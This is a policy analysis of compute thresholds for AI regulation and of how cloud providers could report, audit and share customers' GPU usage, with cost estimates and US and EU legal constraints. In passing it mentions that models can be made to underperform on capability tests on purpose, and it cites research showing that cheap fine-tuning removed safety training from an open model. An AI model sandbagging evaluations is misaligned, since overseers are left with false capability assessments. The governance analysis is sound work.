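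Fine-tuning is harder to detect than the original training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a typical figure of less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23, or about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A customer could do that with 100 H100s in a month. Seferis and Fist point to research in which a small amount of fine-tuning cheaply removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2 13B. They designed their method to detect the training of new leading models, and they say it can't handle this case. If the developer of a very capable model publishes its parameters, the dangerous step may be fine-tuning that no cloud provider would notice.

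Models can also become more capable after training. A user can have a model reason at length, or generate 100 answers and keep the best. The second approach uses about 100 times as much computing per question, all of it inference. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the purpose of thresholds for developers, because it is mostly users who decide how much computing goes into each answer. That division of responsibility is sensible, but it means the training figure a regulator sees understates what the model can do for somebody with a large budget. The extra hours appear on a cloud bill, but no compute threshold counts them.

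Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2. Legislators could lower the threshold to catch them, but a general threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover anyone who kept 100 H100s busy for a month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

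### A filter or a measure of danger?

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly don't dispute these examples because, like Heim and Koessler, they treat a threshold as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise argues that a threshold should not be an end in itself and should come with a procedure for updating it. But it also suggests that courts and regulators could treat compute as an indicator of how much risk a system poses. For that, compute would have to rank models correctly by risk, not just catch most of the ones worth examining, and distillation and fine-tuning make correct ranking much harder.

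Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Their approach answers some of Hooker's objections, because the threshold is no longer arbitrary and doesn't become obsolete, since it rises with the largest training runs. For smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, they point to the Commission's power to classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its compute.

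Checking only the largest training runs makes sense if the danger comes mainly from abilities that no earlier model had, since new abilities have tended to appear in those runs first. But if the danger comes from particular abilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, a model that was among the 20 largest in 2024 is no safer once 20 larger ones have overtaken it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on keeping dangerous AI from spreading, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of an ability but may not contain it permanently. A compute filter probably has the same limit, but it gives regulators a chance to examine a new ability while only a few well-funded developers have it.

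The alternatives to a compute threshold also have weaknesses. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold based on the cost of training, but computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, and nobody has agreed whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Test scores measure ability directly, but only once the model exists, and a developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose. Compute is the only one of these measures that a cloud provider can help check during training.

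The Commission can classify a model below the threshold by its abilities, but somebody has to test the model first. Usage records can't show which of the thousands of customers with 100 GPUs to start with.

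## How would reporting and auditing work, and what burden would they add?

A law that relied on usage records would have to specify which customers cloud providers must report, what they must report and how often. Reporting a large customer's GPU-hours should be cheap, because providers already count them for billing. Checking who customers are and finding out what they used the chips for costs more. The US government has published cost estimates for two related rules, but nobody seems to have published a count of the customers that a scheme for large AI training runs would cover.

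### Warnings before the threshold

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, a provider keeps a running total of each customer's computation and gets a warning as the total nears the threshold. The provider must complete an identity check before the customer reaches the threshold. The customer supplies its registration papers, the names of its directors, and personal details of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It also describes in general terms what it wants the chips for. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing the check, the provider cuts off its access.

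Providers report customers that cross the threshold only if they fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk could include being on a US trade blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or an order for far more computing than today's leading models need. Providers keep records on the rest in case an investigator asks for them. This suits export control, but a regulator who wanted to check developers' own declarations would need figures for every large customer.

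In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested a second, much coarser report. Every six months, providers would tell the department how much computing they had contracted to each region. A jump in small orders from one country might mean that developers there were splitting up their training. Heim and Egan expected this report to add very little work, since providers probably track these totals already.

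### Audits twice a year

The compute provisioning audits in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would check a possible licence condition that limits how much computing a foreign cloud provider may supply to certain customers. They have four steps:

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and billing records for the period and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds readings of utilisation or power draw if it has them.
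2. It calculates each customer's FLOP from the number of chips, their peak speed, the active time and the utilisation, using a default utilisation if it has no measurement.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the GPU-hours on the bill.
4. It sends the results and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or to an accredited auditor.

The provider carries out all four steps, so the process is an audit only if someone else checks the report against the original records. BIS could do that itself or accredit private firms to do it, but it has no accreditation system yet.

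The paper rates the method as novel because nobody uses it for export control today. It rates the method as moderately effective because it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around it, and as relatively invasive because it needs limited access to a company's systems. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and don't come from tests. To limit the intrusion, the paper proposes auditing only customers that exceed a set number of GPU-hours per quarter in high-risk countries.

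### An audit of one invented customer

Suppose a licence forbids a provider, Example Cloud, to supply more than 10^25 FLOP to any one customer in six months. Larkfield, an invented software company, reserves 1,800 H100s from 1 January to 30 June. The allocation log shows 7.8 million GPU-hours, but Larkfield's bill shows only 6.7 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the billed hours amount to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit. The auditor asks what happened to the other 1.1 million hours.

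| Record | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Allocation log for the reservation | 7.8 |
| Billed to Larkfield | 6.7 |
| Difference | 1.1 |
| Credited because servers were broken | 0.2 |
| Billed to a second account, Larkfield Research | 0.9 |

Example Cloud's repair log accounts for 0.2 million hours, when the servers were out of service. The remaining hours appear on the bill of Larkfield Research, which ran machines from the same reservation. The auditor finds this second account through the reservation number on both bills, and the identity check shows that one parent company owns both customers. Together they used 7.6 million GPU-hours, or about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit.

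Larkfield could still contest the result by arguing that its average utilisation was below 37%, which would bring the total back under 10^25 FLOP. Neither the bill nor the allocation log can show whether it was. A limit written in GPU-hours for each type of chip would avoid the dispute, but a customer with skilled engineers would then get more computation out of the same allowance.

A server missing from both the log and the bill would cause no mismatch between them. Inspectors could visit the building and count the machines, but an operator could stage the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. The paper advises inspectors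 to test whether the equipment runs.

Twice-yearly reports also arrive late. A 100-day training run that started on 1 January would end in April, but the report covering it would not reach BIS until July. With Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, Example Cloud would have had alerts about Larkfield in late March and mid-May if it was already counting both accounts together. The second alert would have come about a month before the total passed 10^25 FLOP in mid-June. The warnings are better for stopping a run, and the audits are better for checking compliance afterwards. Both can use the same records.

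### Sharing information between providers

Larkfield was fairly easy to catch because both accounts were with one provider. If it had rented half its chips from another provider, neither provider would have seen the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore recommends a platform on which cloud providers share information, like those banks use to detect fraud.

Competitors who exchange details about their customers may break American antitrust law. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for cloud providers, or a law that protects this kind of sharing.

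Private set intersection would reduce how much the providers have to reveal. Suppose Example Cloud and a rival each have a list of customers near the threshold. Each company encodes its list so that the two can find matching entries without reading the rest. They learn that Larkfield is on both lists, but neither sees the other's remaining customers. They would then have to add up Larkfield's usage across both providers or ask a regulator to do so.

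This works only if the customer is near the threshold with at least one provider. A developer that uses 20% of the threshold at each of five providers would reach it without appearing on any list. Providers could lower the cut-off to 10%, but then they would have to check and match many more customers.

Heim and Egan also suggest that regional totals could flow one way, from providers to the government. If providers reported individual customers' usage the same way, a regulator could add up each customer's hours across providers without any provider seeing a competitor's sales. The government would then hold a list of the largest AI customers and how much they use, which raises privacy questions.

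### The government's cost estimates

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated the cost of its January 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify foreign customers and report certain training runs. The table gives the annual cost to all companies combined, with one-off costs spread over ten years.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $0.4 million |
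| Designing an identity-check programme | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programme | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying it each year | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Explaining the rules to foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $277,000 | $171.7 million |

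(The department's published range starts slightly lower, at $270,672, because it took that figure from a calculation with a different discount rate.)

The high total is about 620 times the low one, mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes 25 providers, 20 of which would have to set up a programme. The high estimate assumes 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of those resellers did not resell cloud services. It also assumes 1,000 new foreign accounts per company each year instead of 100. The cost per company setting up a programme is about $14,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

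Reports on AI training and paperwork from resellers together make up only about 9% of the total burden in both the low and high estimates. Checking customers and updating the programme make up 84% of the high estimate.

The department expected a provider to need 20 minutes, on average, to report a training run. That is believable if the provider already knows about the run and only has to fill in a form. The estimate leaves out the time a provider might need to discover the run by collecting telemetry, classifying workloads or questioning customers. The department could leave those tasks out because the proposal required providers to report only what they knew or should have known. An estimate for a stricter rule would have to include them.

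The proposal's estimate of the government's costs appears to contain an error. The department expected 500 notifications a year, and assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour. That comes to about $1.02 million, but the proposal gives $409,200, which would be correct if each official spent four hours per notification.

The September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) was narrower. It covered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds. These companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about their current activities and their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, and they would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify one.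 After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At the hourly rates in the January proposal ($118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer), the total would be between $590,000 and $785,000. But the estimate covers companies reporting on their own models and clusters. It leaves out the time a cloud provider would need to measure what its customers do and the time an auditor would need to check the answers.

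### What cloud companies said it would cost

The department's estimate of $39 per identity check drew the sharpest criticism. It assumed that one employee could collect and verify a customer's details in 20 minutes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which a single review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The department also estimated that designing an identity-check programme would take 80 hours and cost $9,440. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering and more than $1 million to set one up.

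The coalition also argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It said the proposal's definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover web hosting. Nearly 200 million websites are online at any time, so if web hosting counts, the department's figure of at most 1,000 new accounts per company would be far too low.

Both arguments are strong against a rule that covers every foreign customer. If someone rents a small web server for $10 a month, even a $39 check costs the provider almost four months of revenue. The arguments are much weaker for a customer like Larkfield, which would pay $3,600 an hour for its 1,800 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. The most expensive bank review in the survey would cost less than Larkfield would pay for 80 minutes of use.

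Small providers have a better case against the cost when they serve only one or two large customers. A company that earns $14 million a year from its only large AI client would spend about 7% of that on a $1 million identity-check system. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to vary the requirements by a provider's size and risk, using the Census Bureau's industry classification. For AI training, the number of accelerators would be a better measure of size, because a specialised GPU cloud may have few employees but thousands of accelerators, while a large web host may have none suited to training.

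The department refused to exempt small companies altogether, because attackers could use them to reach the wider network. But it offered to let a provider adopt another company's identity-check programme, which would spread the design costs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" approach, in which providers that join a programme to deter abuse might earn an exemption from the identity checks.

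Some objections were more about what providers could know. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several trade associations told the department that cloud companies don't readily have information about their customers' AI training practices. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads, and asked the department to let providers rely on a customer's statement about its models.

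Heim and Egan's claim that usage totals are readily available is consistent with this, because total hours show little about what the computing was for. Reporting GPU-hours therefore adds much less work than reporting whether a customer is training a model that could help hackers. Voci recommended separating the AI rules from the general identity checks, which would have made the cost of each easier to see.

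### Would only a few customers be covered?

Egan and Heim respond to complaints about cost by arguing that a high threshold affects only a few customers at a few well-funded providers. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which they say cost $50 million to train. BIS's estimate of at most 15 companies supports their argument, but it counted developers and cluster owners in 2024, when almost no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Each of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates now has far more computing power than a training run of that size needs.

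There doesn't appear to be a good public figure for how many cloud customers use more than a given number of GPU-hours. Providers know, but they treat customer lists as trade secrets. However, the number of chips available limits how many large customers there can be. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 800 H100s running for a year. One million rented H100s could support at most 1,250 customers using that much compute in a year.

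| Computation in a year | Million H100-hours | H100s running all year | Most customers per million rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 | 80 | 12,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 800 | 1,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 | 8,000 | 125 |

The true numbers are probably much lower, because a few customers rent a large share of the chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Divided evenly, that would be enough for more than 3,600 customers at the level of 10^25 FLOP.

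The reply therefore looks right for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even several million H100s rented to other customers could support only a few hundred users of that size, and the real figure may be a few dozen. The answer is less clear for 10^25 FLOP, because using that much takes only about $14 million a year, and hundreds of companies or more could be spending that. Many of them will be serving chatbots rather than training models, but a provider that works from bills would have to include them.

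Split training weakens the reply further. Providers would have to track customers at 10^24 FLOP to notice a developer that divides a 10^25 FLOP run among ten accounts, so the ceiling rises tenfold. They would also need to know who owns each account. Egan and Heim suggested adding light identity checks for all customers and reserving detailed checks for those above the threshold. That would bring back part of the burden that the high threshold was meant to avoid.

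A regulator could ask the largest cloud providers how many of their customers use more than each of several amounts of GPU-hours a year. The providers could answer from their billing records without naming anyone, and the regulator could then choose a threshold knowing how many customers it would affect.

### A rough budget for one provider

The provider in the earlier false-alarm example ran 10,000 workloads a month, 100 of them large. Suppose each large workload belongs to a different customer and the provider has to cover only those 100. The table combines the department's $118 hourly rate with the industry figures and some invented assumptions.

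| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting billing and allocation data | 80 staff hours for each half-yearly report | $19,000 a year |
| Agreeing a common format | No published estimate | Unknown |
| Setting up identity checks | Department's estimate, or that of the coalition's member | $9,440 to over $1 million, once |
| Checking 100 customers | $39 to $4,500 each | $4,000 to $450,000 a year |
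| Preparing a training classifier | Ten one-day recordings on 3,300 H100s at $2 an hour | $1.6 million for each type of cluster |
| Investigating alarms | Four a month, 20 staff hours each | $113,000 a year |

Adopting the common format may not take much work, because large providers already support FOCUS, the billing format described earlier. They would still have to agree on how to name each type of chip and how to mark accounts that have the same owner.

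Storing telemetry should also be cheap. The 2,000 GPUs in the earlier example produce 570 billion readings a year, which at four bytes each take up about 2.3 terabytes and fit on one disk. Installing the monitoring system and protecting it from tampering would cost more, but nobody seems to have published a figure for either.

On these assumptions, reporting hours for known customers costs less than $500,000 a year after the initial set-up. Finding out what the chips were doing adds at least $1.7 million in the first year, mostly for recordings that providers with similar hardware could share. If the rule required investigation of every alarm from all 10,000 workloads, the provider would have about 402 alarms to investigate each month instead of four, and staff costs would rise to $11.4 million a year.

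Even the higher figures are small compared with a large provider's revenue. If each of the 100 customers paid $14 million a year, the provider would earn $1.4 billion a year from them.

### How banking compares

The cost of compliance in banking has grown far beyond these estimates. Egan and Heim cite a figure of $40.7 billion for what American financial institutions spent on preventing financial crime in 2022. That is nearly 180 times the $229 million, including money for 350 staff, that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects banks' reports.

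The $40.7 billion figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than transaction reports. Even so, the Commerce Department's highest cost estimate for its cloud rule is less than 0.5% of that figure.

The main reason for the difference is volume. A shop or a restaurant can easily take in $10,000 in cash in a day, so banks file millions of transaction reports a year. A cloud customer has to spend roughly 1,400 times that $10,000 to reach 10^25 FLOP. In the bank survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites, most banks carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 identity reviews a month, and 97% had at least 500 full-time employees for the work. A scheme with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably cover fewer customers worldwide than one such bank reviews in a month.

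A narrow reporting duty can expand, as it has in banking. American banks now have to assess each customer's risk, watch for changes and report suspicious activity, as well as report large cash transactions. A compute scheme could also expand if regulators kept lowering the threshold to catch split training or more efficient models.

### Would customers move abroad?

Voci argues that the comparison with banks doesn't hold internationally. International bodies have set common standards for checking bank customers, so a person who dislikes one country's rules will find similar ones in most others. Cloud computing has no such standards, and foreign providers generally don't verify identities. American providers could therefore lose customers to European companies, or to Chinese ones that sell below cost to win market share. CCIA (2024) added in its comments that reports on AI models would damage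 public trust in American providers.

Heim and Egan accept that strict rules in one country could push customers, and even cloud companies, elsewhere, so they recommend working with other governments on a common scheme. In their joint letter, the trade associations instead proposed requiring reports on AI models only for customers from countries of concern.

None of these comments estimates how many customers would leave. Customers who rent a few ordinary servers could move in an afternoon, so checking every account might well drive some of them away. Customers who need 10,000 linked H100s have far fewer providers to choose from, and since November 2026 American export rules have also restricted what many foreign data centres may do with such chips. Limiting the scheme to countries of concern would keep most customers content, but it would not help check whether American or European developers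 comply with SB 53 or the AI Act.

### Is there evidence that it would work?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, doubted that the January 2024 rule was worth its costs. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) points out that the government had published few details of the threat. The Commerce Department said that it lacked the data to value the benefits. The comments also quote a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that checking foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse of American cloud services.

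The committee's conclusion was about hackers, who can do a lot of damage from one rented server and often use stolen accounts. Voci cites a finding that in 2023, after breaking into one computer, intruders took an average of 62 minutes to reach others on the same network. An identity check can do little about an attack that fast. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and usually a negotiated contract, so the provider has much more time to find out who the customer is. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence against checks on the largest customers, but there is no direct evidence for them either.

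### Who would read the reports?

BIS would receive the reports under most of the American proposals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the bureau as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 to cover all of the bureau's work on export controls, and the paper predicts a shortfall even if Congress grants the full amount.

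Reading the reports would take a small part of that budget. If 1,000 customers were covered, BIS would get 2,000 customer reports a year. The Commerce Department assumed 20 staff hours per report for its cloud rule. At that rate, reading them would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time officials, and cost $4.1 million at $102.30 an hour.

Finding officials who understand the reports could be harder than paying them. Egan and Heim warn that cloud companies know much more about the technology than a new regulator would, and that a regulator that depends on them for advice may come to serve their interests. They recommend a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department that also draws on outside researchers. Because so few customers use computing on this scale, the unit could investigate some of them individually and do spot checks. Egan and Heim also suggest paying rewards to employees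 who report violations, as American financial regulators do.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* would leave more of the work to private auditors and software. Companies would upload their documents to an online platform, where language models would do much of the initial review. In an audit like Larkfield's, software could easily find the 1.1-million-hour gap, but a person would still have to ask Example Cloud for its repair log and decide whether to believe it.

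## What would the records reveal about customers, and what does the law allow?

Competitors could learn little from a developer's yearly total of GPU-hours beyond what they can already estimate. Daily figures may show when the developer is training a new model, and detailed telemetry may reveal the model's size. American law probably allows the government to require totals, but it protects customers' code and data much more strongly. How it treats telemetry is less certain. European law protects the people named in the records, and it can also make it difficult for a cloud provider to comply when a foreign government asks for the records.

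### What a competitor could learn

A yearly total from OpenAI's providers would replace Epoch AI's rough estimate of OpenAI's computing with a single figure, and several years of totals would show how fast the company was growing. Investors and competitors would find this useful, but they could not learn from the totals what OpenAI was working on.

Daily chip counts are more sensitive. Suppose a developer's allocation jumps from 5,000 to 29,000 linked H100s on 3 March and falls back 100 days later. At 40% utilisation, 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A competitor who saw the counts could guess in March that a large model was coming, and in June that it was nearly ready. The extra chips might have served a popular chatbot instead, but the competitor could still bring forward its own launch on the strength of the guess.

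Telemetry could reveal features of the customer's model. Updates in parallel training are normally about as large as the model, so if traffic readings showed updates of 800 gigabytes, the model would probably have about 400 billion 16-bit parameters. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the formula based on parameters and tokens would then give about 42 trillion tokens of training data, another figure that developers often keep secret. The estimate would be much rougher for real training, which mixes several kinds of traffic, but the MIT experiments identified types of model from GPU readings alone.

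### When the provider is also a competitor

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX develop their own AI models and also rent chips to other developers. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, an American competition regulator, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies gained access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* lists development methods, confidential chip designs and revenue figures as examples, and says a provider could use such information to build competing products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that this could undermine fair competition.

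Most of that information isn't in usage records, and providers hold those records with or without a reporting law. But a law could change who inside a provider studies them. If SpaceX had to classify its customers' workloads, it would have to examine how Anthropic, a competitor, uses SpaceX's chips. The law could require compliance staff to work separately from the provider's AI developers, forbid using the results for anything but compliance, and make the provider log who opens each record.

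Heim and colleagues expect oversight to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover few providers and only very large customers. That is a reasonable answer to worries about compliance costs, but it does little to address confidentiality, since the largest customers are the most likely to compete with their providers.

### Usage totals and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines whether requiring cloud providers to report their customers' activity would violate the amendment. Courts generally find that a search has taken place if the government intrudes on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private.

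Under the "third-party doctrine", people usually lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and in 1979 to dialled telephone numbers. Lu argues that the doctrine probably also covers records of how much computing a customer bought and used, because providers need these records for routine business.

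A customer that encrypts its data wants to keep it private, but courts have not settled whether encryption makes it reasonable to expect privacy in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not historically protect. Other scholars reply that nobody can learn or guess a good encryption key, so encryption is more like a lock. Lu finds the lock comparison more persuasive, partly because the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since 2001.

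The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) supports both parts of Lu's analysis. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of phone location data from Google. The Court held that this was a search, because location data is far more revealing than bank records or dialled numbers, and phone users don't really choose to share it. Neither reason applies well to a company that signs a contract for 2,000 GPUs and checks its invoice. But the Court also compared location data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer could argue the same about its model's parameters.

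Some courts still apply the third-party doctrine to quite personal information. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. A company seems even less likely to have one in records of its GPU-hours.

It is harder to say whether collecting telemetry would be a search. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a heat camera at it, although the camera showed only how warm the walls were. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city was searching homes when its meters recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. (The court found the search reasonable, in part because the city wasn't looking for crimes.) Both cases were about homes, and businesses usually get less protection. Still, a customer could argue that readings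 taken every second reveal what is happening inside its rented machines in much the same way. If a court agreed, even a short sample would be a search, because *Chatrie* rejected the idea that a search can be too small to count.

Providers have rights over their own business records too. The closest precedent for a compute-reporting law is a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions. But in 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to contest the demand first. A law that lets officials request usage records should let providers contest a request before complying.

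The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving a customer's records to American authorities, with exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. Unless a new federal law adds another exception, a provider can't simply decide to send the government a list of its largest AI customers.

### When a provider becomes the government's agent

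The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent, and the Amendment then applies. To decide this, some appeals courts look mainly at the company's intentions and whether the government knew about the search, while others also consider whether the government compelled it.

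Most of the relevant cases involve images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images when they know about them, but not to look for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law had forced it to. Lu puts the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the same category, since it would have required cloud providers to report training runs they knew about. But the proposal also covered runs that a provider should have known about, which would have given providers a reason to look for them.

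A law requiring providers to run a training classifier on every large customer would come much closer to compulsion. Providers could point out that their terms of service already forbid harmful uses, which gives them a business reason to check. Lu doubts this argument would be convincing if the checks began only after a law required them. Compulsion alone wouldn't make the reports illegal, though. If customers have no protected privacy in their GPU-hours, counting those hours isn't a search, even if the government orders the provider to do it.

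If software automatically flags a training run and no employee checks it, officials who then examine the customer's data may learn more than the provider knew. In cases about flagged images, two federal appeals courts have treated this as a new search by the government, and two others have not. A provider faces less legal risk in all four courts if it checks flagged runs itself and does so for its own reasons.

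### Are the terms of service enough?

A search is legal without a warrant if the customer voluntarily consents. Providers might try to get that consent through their terms of service, but courts disagree about whether accepting the terms counts as consent. One federal court found that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his online folders by accepting terms that let Microsoft inspect them. An appeals court, however, held that people kept their privacy rights in their emails even though the internet provider's terms allowed it to read them. A third court looked at how clearly the terms warned users that the company would help the police.

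Lu found that the terms for AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice that the provider will monitor content for law enforcement. These terms are weak evidence of consent. A clause specifically about monitoring would be stronger evidence, especially in a contract for thousands of GPUs, which the customer's lawyers will have read. But if the government required every provider to include the clause, a developer could reasonably argue that it had no real choice.

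### Reporting facts and judging models

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, which can include making them file reports. Courts are most lenient under a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. Under this test, the government may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the duty is not too burdensome and the disclosure reasonably serves a substantial public interest.

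Lu thinks a requirement to report a customer's name, the dates of a training run and the amount of computing used would hold up in court, because the provider already has this information and reporting it takes little or no judgement. A requirement to report whether a model could help hackers is much harder to defend. The provider would have to decide which activities are malicious and predict what the model can do, possibly without being able to see the customer's data. A court might then apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

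Newer cases make the lenient test less dependable. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts have narrowed both what counts as uncontroversial and what counts as commercial speech. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked much of a state law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. According to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court applied strict scrutiny because the reports forced companies to express views on contested topics. Reporting GPU-hours is very different from expressing such views.

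A more relevant case concerns AI training data. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they trained their models on, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. In reasoning reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give buyers information about the products on the market. But instead of the *Zauderer* test, he chose a stricter one based on whether a law demands more than it needs to, and he left that question for later in the case. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

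Bernal's reasoning doesn't easily apply to usage reports, because a confidential report to the Commerce Department gives buyers no information. A court would need a different reason to treat it as commercial speech. But companies routinely send the government private figures on taxes and wages, and courts rarely see such reporting as a free speech dispute. Lu's conclusion about objective totals therefore still looks right, although the legal reasoning for it is less certain than it was in 2025.

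xAI also argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the court thought this claim unlikely to succeed as written, because xAI had described its secrets too vaguely. A developer whose daily chip counts gave away its launch plans could make a more specific complaint, but mainly if the government published them.

### Could the government demand a way into encrypted data?

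Lu's most ambitious argument is that the government can't force cloud providers to build a way around their own encryption. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the late 1990s. A provider that had promised its customers privacy would have to write code that contradicted the promise, which Lu considers compelled speech. Lu expects such a law to fail strict scrutiny because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, and the developers of those models could add their own encryption.

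Courts protect code for the ideas it expresses, but some scholars argue that encryption software simply performs a function. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such software is protected speech. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but it found another way into the phone before a court could settle the dispute (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). A scheme based on GPU-hours avoids the problem because nobody has to decrypt anything.

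Bernabei and colleagues were fairly optimistic about cooperation, because leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments and OpenAI's chief executive had called for an international agency to verify computing. But xAI's lawsuit suggests that at least some developers will fight disclosure duties in court.

### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, so it normally doesn't cover a company's total GPU-hours. It does cover the names of directors and owners collected in the accompanying identity checks, and the internet addresses that providers log when employees sign in. A provider may process this information if EU or member-state law requires it, but must not collect or pass on more than the purpose needs. An American reporting rule does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a provider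 would need another justification for sending the same names to the US government.

A rule that made providers keep records for years would also have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data on everybody's calls and messages for six months to two years. Keeping records of the GPU-hours of a few hundred companies is a far smaller intrusion, but a duty to keep sign-in logs for every cloud user could be challenged on similar grounds.

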